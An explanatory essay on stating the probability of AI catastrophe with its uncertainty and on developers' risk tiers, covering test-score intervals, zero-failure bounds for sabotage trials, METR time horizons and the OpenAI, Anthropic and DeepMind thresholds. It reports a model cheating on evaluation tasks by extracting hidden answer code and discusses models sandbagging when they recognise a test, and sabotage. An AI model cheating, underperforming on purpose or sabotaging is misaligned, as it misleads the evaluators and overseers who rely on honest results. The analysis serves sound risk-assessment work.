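# Stating the Likelihood of AI Catastrophe with Its Uncertainty, and Assigning AI Models to Risk Tiers

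## What a judgement about catastrophic AI risk contains

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, test them for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. They worry, for example, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer networks, or could sabotage the organisation using it. Each company uses the results to decide how much protection a model needs, and many publish a statement of the danger. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would count as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Regulators and outside evaluators now make similar judgements.

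Risk, in this work, means the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, as defined in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which is also the usual definition in safety engineering. "Catastrophic" has no agreed cut-off. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word in its plain meaning, for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves numerical definitions to laws such as California's SB 53.

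### What "the risk is low" leaves out

If a developer writes that its new model poses a low risk of catastrophe, a reader who wants to act on that statement has to ask many questions.

A statement that risk is low has to name the event it refers to, and some events in real risk reports are hard to define precisely. For example, Anthropic assesses the risk of sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes some later catastrophe more likely. The company gives a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of an effect large enough to worry it, but this leaves the starting likelihood unspecified. A rise from 2% to 3% and a rise from 0.02% to 0.03% both fit, though the first adds a hundred times as much probability as the second.

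A judgement about catastrophic AI risk should state the period it covers. Older industries build the period into the unit. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would log 30 million flight-hours a year, so at exactly that limit it would have such a failure about once in 33 years. AI risk assessments usually give the date of their evidence, which is not the period the risk covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an independent evaluation group's pilot study of AI agents inside four large developers, has an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic's earlier pilot report on sabotage (2025) described the state of affairs up to 20 August of that year and found a "very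 low, but not completely negligible" risk of model actions that contribute to *later* catastrophic outcomes. That finding is much more informative than "the risk is low" because it names the event, the model and the date of the evidence, but it gives no end date for "later".

The judgement also contains a severity and a probability. A catastrophe that kills a thousand people and one that kills a hundred million call for different precautions, and "low" can mean one in twenty to one reader and one in a million to another. Developers seldom give figures for severity and probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies, and one of its criteria is whether a developer states the risk it will tolerate as a numerical severity times a numerical probability. One framework scored 0% on this criterion because it gave no probability for any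 of its specific risks.

The reader also needs to know how confident the developer is in its estimate, which safeguards the estimate assumes, and what the developer is comparing the model with. An estimate that assumes working misuse filters is of little use for judging the risk after someone steals the model and removes the filters.

Here is an invented statement with all the parts in place:

> If the developer keeps its present misuse filters and access controls running, there is a 0.2% probability (90% credible interval: 0.01% to 2%) that in 2027 people using this model will carry out a cyberattack that does more than $10 billion of damage and that they could not have carried out with the tools of late 2025.

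This judgement is awkward, and the upper end of its interval is 200 times the lower end. But a reader can see what would count against it and ask what happens if the filters fail.

### Probability, and uncertainty about it

A "0.2% probability" can be either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases, such as the share of a city's cars stolen each year. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, given what they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. Degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability, and someone who makes many forecasts can compare them with what happened.

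AI catastrophes are rare or have never happened, and the technology changes with every release, so there are hardly any comparable cases to count. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, contrasts this with ordinary computer intrusions, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on. A published probability of AI catastrophe is therefore somebody's degree of belief, however much calculation went into it.

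Lohn uses a six-sided die to separate two kinds of uncertainty. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. You don't know which face a roll will show, and this is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. You also don't know what is on the other three faces, and this is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Seeing the hidden faces would remove the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty. Lohn holds, and it is hard to disagree, that ignorance far outweighs randomness in questions about AI catastrophe.

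A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the assumptions. The same die provides an example. Assume that each hidden face has a one-in-three chance of having a star, matching the share among the faces already seen. The true chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 (no hidden stars) and 4/6 (three hidden stars), with an average of 1/3. The range from 1/6 to 3/6 leaves out only the case of three hidden stars, which has probability 1/27. That range therefore contains the true value with probability 26/27, making it a credible interval of about 96%.

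The average and the probability attached to the range both depend on what we assume about the hidden faces. If we instead assume that each has an even chance of bearing a star, the average rises from 1/3 to 5/12, and the same range holds the true value with a probability of only 7/8, about 88%, even though nobody has looked at another face. Neither calculation allows for a loaded die. That would be an example of model error, the possibility that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong. A credible interval covers model error only if the analyst has found a way to build it in.

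A different die, with two stars and four blanks all in plain view, also gives a chance of 1/3, which is why a single probability cannot show both how likely an event is and how much evidence supports the estimate. (Lohn proposes to report belief and plausibility, two measures from outside ordinary probability theory, alongside it.)

Multiplying probability by severity has a similar effect. Expected harm is the size of each possible outcome times its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected harm of 10 deaths, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths. The figure is useful for comparing policies across many small hazards. For catastrophes, people want to know both the probability and the severity, which the figure hides, so a complete statement gives them separately.

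### Added risk, total risk and what safeguards leave

Suppose that the chance of a certain kind of attack next year is 1.0% in a world with only existing tools. If a developer releases its model with no safeguards, the chance is 1.5%; with safeguards, it is 1.1%. (The numbers are invented.)

Absolute risk is the total risk, here 1.1% with safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline, here 0.5 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 with them. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards; engineers call the level before safeguards the inherent risk. The developer could truthfully describe this same situation in three ways that leave very different impressions: its model adds a tenth of a percentage point, its model makes the attack 10% more likely, or its safeguards remove four fifths of the added danger.

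Estimates of marginal risk often start from uplift, the increase in someone's chance of success that comes from using an AI model. They also depend on the baseline, which varies between developers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases add up to a large one. In the example above, if each new model adds 0.1 points over the one before it, ten releases double the original risk, yet developers can describe each model's contribution as small.

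The obvious remedy is to report an absolute figure as well, which Anthropic undertakes to do. It defines its marginal risk as what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems, and its absolute risk as the level the world would face if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute figure is a useful check on the "others are just as bad" defence, but it doesn't estimate the risk the world faces now, because other developers' practices differ.

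### Thresholds and tiers

A capability is something a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stated safeguards when a model reaches it. An example is the ability to give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit stated as likelihood and size of harm. In an example for AI from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

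Models with the same capability can pose different risks. For example, a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, poses less risk on a locked server than circulating on the internet. Capability thresholds tend to miss such differences, and Ziosi and colleagues criticise them for leaving out outside factors such as who the likely attackers are. Risk thresholds include those factors, but they require an estimate of the risk, which nobody can yet produce reliably and which a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set low. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use models of how harm comes about to find the level of capability at which a system would exceed that risk, and then rely mainly on that level in its decisions. This seems sensible so long as the company actually carries out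 the middle step. Otherwise, the capability threshold has no known connection to any amount of harm.

Whatever the unit, a threshold isn't much use if people can't agree whether a model has crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a fair standard: several evaluators with access to the same resources should reach the same conclusion.

A risk tier is a predefined category in which an assessor places a model, and each tier has safeguards attached. Thresholds separate the tiers. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) sketch a scheme that runs from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", based on both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They want tiers to be quantitative wherever the numbers are good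 enough. Developers' own tiers are based mostly on capability thresholds, so two companies' "high" tiers may not represent the same level of danger.

### From a test score to a published judgement

A judgement about a particular model usually begins a long way from any catastrophe, with something like 62 correct answers out of 100 on a set of laboratory or hacking problems. It reaches the public after four more steps:

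1. **Test score.** The model gets 62 out of 100.
2. **Estimate of ability.** The assessor infers what the model could do on the whole range of relevant tasks, with good tools and a skilled user. A weak attempt at capability elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, makes this estimate too low.
3. **Tier.** The assessor compares the estimate with a threshold and places the model.
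4. **Chance and size of harm.** Someone estimates how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would help them, how often they would get past the safeguards, and how much damage would follow. (For sabotage the questions concern the model's own behaviour.)
5. **Published statement.** The developer puts the result into words or numbers.

Caputo and colleagues would swap the third and fourth steps, so that an estimate of the form "X% chance of Y harm" determines the tier. In the order most developers follow, they can assign a model to a tier and apply that tier's safeguards before anyone has estimated a probability of harm. The fourth step may then happen informally or not at all.

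The score is evidence only about the start of this chain. It doesn't measure how many terrorist groups exist or how well a filter will hold up next spring. Even the step from test to tier is imprecise. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. One way to allow for this imprecision is a safety margin, a gap between the level that triggers action and the level judged dangerous. Caputo and colleagues would widen the margin where measurement is poor, and widen it further in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave it out.

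The last step, expressing the estimate, also loses information. The European code lets a developer use a score such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution, and these formats preserve very different amounts of what the assessor knew. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned model behaviour from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Raising a rating for that reason is proper, just as your probability of a star should rise if you learn that you may have misread one of the blank faces on the die. But a reader who saw only the new rating could not tell whether Anthropic had found evidence of greater danger or had lost confidence in its earlier evidence of safety.

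## How uncertain a capability test result is

Suppose a developer gives a new model 60 tasks that would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and the model completes 33 of them, a pass rate of 55%. On another 60 tasks of the same kind, it might have passed 29 or 38. The developer wants to know the model's pass rate over all tasks of that kind. The difference between that rate and 55% is sampling error, which is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate.

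### The interval around a pass rate

The usual calculation begins with the standard error, the typical distance between the pass rate in a sample and the true rate:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For 33 passes out of 60, it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60), or 6.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 42.4% to 67.6%. Wilson's method, a refinement for small samples, gives 42.5% to 66.9%. The true rate is probably between about two fifths and two thirds, so these 60 expensive tasks give only a rough estimate of it.

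If developers ran many such tests, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the test results and what the developer assumed beforehand. If the developer starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 33 passes and 27 failures give a 95% credible interval of about 42% to 67%, so the distinction makes no practical difference here.

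The choice of method matters more when a test is smaller or its result more lopsided. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, setting the true abilities themselves, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because p × (1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width. A perfect score on 20 questions therefore appears to have no uncertainty. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take a line or two of code.

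### When tasks resemble one another

All these calculations treat the 60 tasks as independent, so that passing one task doesn't make passing any other more likely, once we know the model's overall rate. But it is cheaper to take a dozen ideas and write five variants of each, and a model that fails one variant will probably fail the other four. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

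design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of tasks in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group, which ranges from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for interchangeable ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated ρ for two public tests: 0.74 for school maths problems that share templates, and 0.037 for programming tasks from 12 software projects. In the example, with 12 groups of five tasks, a ρ of 0.037 hardly changes the interval, which becomes 42% to 68%. A ρ of 0.74 gives a design effect of about 4, so the 60 tasks carry as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval runs from 30% to 80%.

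Qiu also measured the effect of using few templates directly, by drawing many sets of 100 maths problems and scoring a small model on each. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary interval was about as wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Corrections that use only the test's own results don't fully correct the problem, because a test with very few groups provides little information about how groups differ. Qiu instead takes ρ from earlier results, which restored nearly the right coverage for ordinary scores, though not for scores that gave the model 16 attempts at each problem.

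The uncertainty of a test result also depends on which rate the developer is estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Running the same 60 tasks many times gives a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, but it reduces the uncertainty about generalized accuracy much less, because the choice of tasks remains a source of error. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about danger nearly always concern generalized accuracy, since attackers won't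 limit themselves to the developer's 60 tasks.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 AI models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it makes more assumptions about the questions.

### When nothing goes wrong in testing

Some tests look for bad outcomes. Say a developer puts an agent through 50 trials to see whether it will sabotage its assigned work, and it never does. The usual formula gives 0%, plus or minus nothing. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean run very surprising. If the rate is r, the chance of 50 clean trials is (1 − r)^50. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives:

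r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

If a model commits no sabotage in 50 trials, its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would lead to about 58,000 acts of sabotage.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 50 trials can easily miss a rate that would matter a great deal. A model that misbehaves once in 100 uses has about a 60% chance of showing no misbehavior in 50 trials, yet it would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million uses. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, because 50 runs of one scenario are mostly evidence about that scenario.

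### METR's time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 55% on one test and 55% on another may reflect very different abilities. METR tries to avoid this problem by measuring ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

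METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in about 80 families of similar tasks. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to:

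odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, a model has even odds (50%) of completing a four-hour task, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) for a one-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) for a 16-hour task.

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the data to imitate the role of chance in which data were collected. A computer draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval. Drawing whole families allows for the resemblance between tasks in the same family. The method seems to work fairly well. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when METR enlarged its task suite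 in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals.

The intervals have become very wide as models have improved. The table below starts with METR's late-2025 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, provides the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and a June evaluation by METR (2026) provides those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

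| Model and scoring | 50% time horizon | Interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 880 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given | n/a |

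GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

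METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The interval accounts for this but not for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

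ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a different correction raises horizons instead. METR's average ignores people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. There is no good case for shifting METR's headline figure in either direction, but its intervals are somewhat too narrow. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time of horizons changes by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasts of the trend, but much less so for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

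The same proportional increase in human time doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Errors that more tasks would not fix

With enough varied tasks, a developer could make a sampling interval as narrow as it liked. The estimate could still be badly wrong.

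Weak elicitation makes a capability test result too low. A model needs suitable instructions, tools and a large enough computing budget to show what it can do. METR tries out agent software on a small development set of tasks, corrects spurious failures, and checks that the model had enough budget. The amount of ability still hidden after that is almost by definition unknown, since an evaluator who knew how to elicit better performance would have done so.

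The effect of one part of elicitation, the number of attempts, is easier to estimate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate on a single attempt is about 50%. A user who can try repeatedly and recognise a success would complete closer to 67% of the tasks.

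A model that recognises a test may also hold back. This lowers its measured ability or, in tests of behaviour, its measured rate of misconduct, so the model looks safer than it is. It also undermines the zero-failure calculation, which works only if the model behaves in the trials as it would in real use. In a February progress report, METR (2026) warned that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, but gave no figure. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, which is evidence that the model could have adjusted its behaviour, but not that it did. The effect is hard to measure because skilful underperformance looks like inability, so any rate that evaluators detect is a minimum.

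Leaked answers push scores up, because a model that saw the solutions in training can succeed from memory. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that withholds its data from developers to prevent this, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. METR checked its own suite by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' time horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7.

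A leak is probably not the main reason for that fall. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and nearly all of the difference came from a few optimisation problems, a type of work that Opus 4.6 does well elsewhere. The fall is better evidence of how much a few tasks can change a time horizon. Undetected cheating can inflate results much more. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success multiplied its estimate by more than 20.

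A test is saturated when a model solves nearly all of its tasks. The pass rate then usually understates what the strongest models can do. If the model in the opening example had passed all 60 tasks, the zero-failure calculation in reverse would put its true pass rate above 95% on tasks of that kind, but the developer would have learned nothing about harder ones.

When a model's horizon is estimated from a fitted curve, better performance can lower the estimate. METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The added successes on easy tasks made the curve steeper, and there were too few long tasks to constrain its far end. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%.

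The tasks may also differ from the activity of concern, which usually makes the model look more capable than it would be in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Real work depends on context and on other people, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when someone judges the result as a whole. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents as significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries, all of which matter in an attack or sabotage. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

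The gap between benchmark results and real-world performance may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google, at 80% success, and finds the benchmark figures 33 and 41 times longer. But the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a broader index of test scores, so the comparison is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. Unrealistic tests can also understate the danger, because a test of an agent working alone leaves out the help a skilled attacker might give whenever the model gets stuck.

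### Reading a result as a lower bound

A success is stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it can break into that network, whatever doubts remain about the prompt or the computing budget. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the evaluator may also have written a poor prompt, stopped the run too early or set a faulty task, or the model may have held back. Many capability results are therefore best read as lower bounds on what a model can do, and users with more time and better tools may get more out of it after release.

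This interpretation holds only if the successes are genuine, so someone has to check for cheating and leaked answers. METR has several people review suspicious runs before finalizing the scores. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that passes 33 of 60 tidy laboratory tasks may do far worse in a real attack. Even on similar tasks, the lower bound of 42% is a safer minimum estimate than the observed 55%, because the model may have happened to get easier tasks.

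A developer that wants to rule out a capability needs an upper bound, which a test alone can seldom provide. Horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on one test task and on information from Anthropic when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Both conclusions are reasonable, but nobody can calculate a 95% interval for them.

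## What the risk tiers are defined by

Someone must decide where a risk tier begins before using an estimate of a model's ability to assign it to that tier. A developer can define that point by what a model can do, by a scenario the model makes possible, or by the harm expected from the model. The table shows how a developer might define a top tier in each of these ways for a hypothetical model that is good at breaking into computers.

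| Tier defined by | Example of a trigger | What the developer must measure | What it must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into a well-defended company network without human help | Success rate on test networks | Whether the test networks resemble real ones, and what success rate counts as "can" |
| Scenario | A small criminal gang could use the model to shut down a regional power grid for a week | How far the model gets people like the gang through each step of the attack | Which scenarios to include, and how much of an obstacle the remaining steps are |
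| Expected harm | The model adds more than a 0.1% chance a year of an attack costing over $10 billion | Ability, number of attackers, failure rate of safeguards, likely damage | How much risk is acceptable, and what to assume where data are missing |

Tiers based on harm are the closest to what people care about, but they are also the hardest to assess with tests. Caputo and colleagues, who wrote up a meeting of experts at Oxford, would still use expected harm wherever an assessor can estimate it. Where that is impossible, they would use scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower tiers. They would use capabilities only as a last resort, although most developers have started with them.

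Meta came closer to defining tiers by scenario. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lists outcomes such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. The test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. With "uniquely" in the test, a model might fall outside the tier simply because a rival's model is equally dangerous.

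### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas. It defines both by "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical capabilities bring a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

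The table gives the trigger for each tier. Italics mark words that OpenAI leaves open to interpretation. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices "*meaningful* counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | It can "enable an expert to develop a *highly dangerous* novel threat vector", or, when connected to tools, can produce a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish "without human intervention" |
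| Cybersecurity | It "removes existing *bottlenecks* to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "*reasonably hardened* targets", or by finding and exploiting "*operationally relevant* vulnerabilities" | With tools but no human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "*many hardened* real-world critical systems", or it can plan and carry out "*novel* strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal |
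| AI self-improvement | Its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a *highly performant* mid-career research engineer assistant" | It is a "*superhuman* research-scientist agent", or it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for *several months*" |

Some of these triggers are more exact than they look. In biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The fixed baseline is good because OpenAI can't argue that a model adds little to what last year's models already offered. But OpenAI doesn't say how much help is "meaningful".

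The generational-improvement trigger can almost be measured. OpenAI's example is taking only four weeks to make an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and anyone who waited for it would learn that a model was Critical only after months of accelerated progress. The leading indicator, a "superhuman" research agent, would give earlier warning but is much harder to define precisely.

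A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in its decisions.

OpenAI uses test scores as evidence of a model's tier, but the scores alone don't determine it. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a tier. A committee of company leaders then reviews the results and applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the committee's recommendations on safeguards.

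These definitions may soon change. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeated the Critical trigger for cybersecurity in nearly the same words in September, when the company first placed a model at that level.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic used to organise its policy around AI Safety Levels, tiers that each had a set of required safeguards. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February, and version 3.4 followed in July. The policy sets out four thresholds, and a developer that crosses one should make "a strong argument" that its systems are safe in the relevant respect. This gives developers more freedom in how they achieve safety, though Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider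 a good risk assessment.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the trigger is the ability to "*significantly* help individuals or groups with *basic* technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, weapons with "*serious potential* for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background.

For novel weapons, the model must be able to "*functionally substitute* for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. Anthropic's footnotes make this much more definite:

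- The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes.
- Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match more closely the threat it has in mind.

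Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, depends on use as well as ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "*extensive* access to sensitive assets", and that have a "*moderate* capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it "*plausible*" that sabotage by the systems could permanently and "*substantially*" raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. A developer can therefore push an unchanged model over this threshold by giving it more access, which couldn't happen if the threshold depended only on capability.

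The threshold for automated research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "*dramatic acceleration*" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as at least twice the normal rate. In its example, effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

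The doubled rate must be measured against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than extra staff or computing power, is substantially responsible, so even this threshold, the most quantitative one, depends on a judgement about causes.

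Anthropic recommends its thresholds for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them unconditionally on its own. It publishes its own plans alongside them. For known weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as robust as its existing ones. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that company and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The same tier may therefore lead to different safeguards depending on what competitors do.

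### Google DeepMind's levels and the European code

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most areas aren't divided into grades like OpenAI's High and Critical. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning evaluations, with an alert threshold meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. The alert threshold provides a safety margin only if models don't go from below it to above the critical level between two rounds of testing.

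Google DeepMind associates its critical levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no definition of "heightened" or "severe". Its instrumental reasoning levels concern a model's ability to get around human control. The company sets no criteria for acceptable misalignment risk because it considers those levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

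The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to define tiers for the main large-scale risks from their models, and leaves the wording of the triggers to them. Signing the code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, though developers may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Developers must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Their safety margins should allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail.

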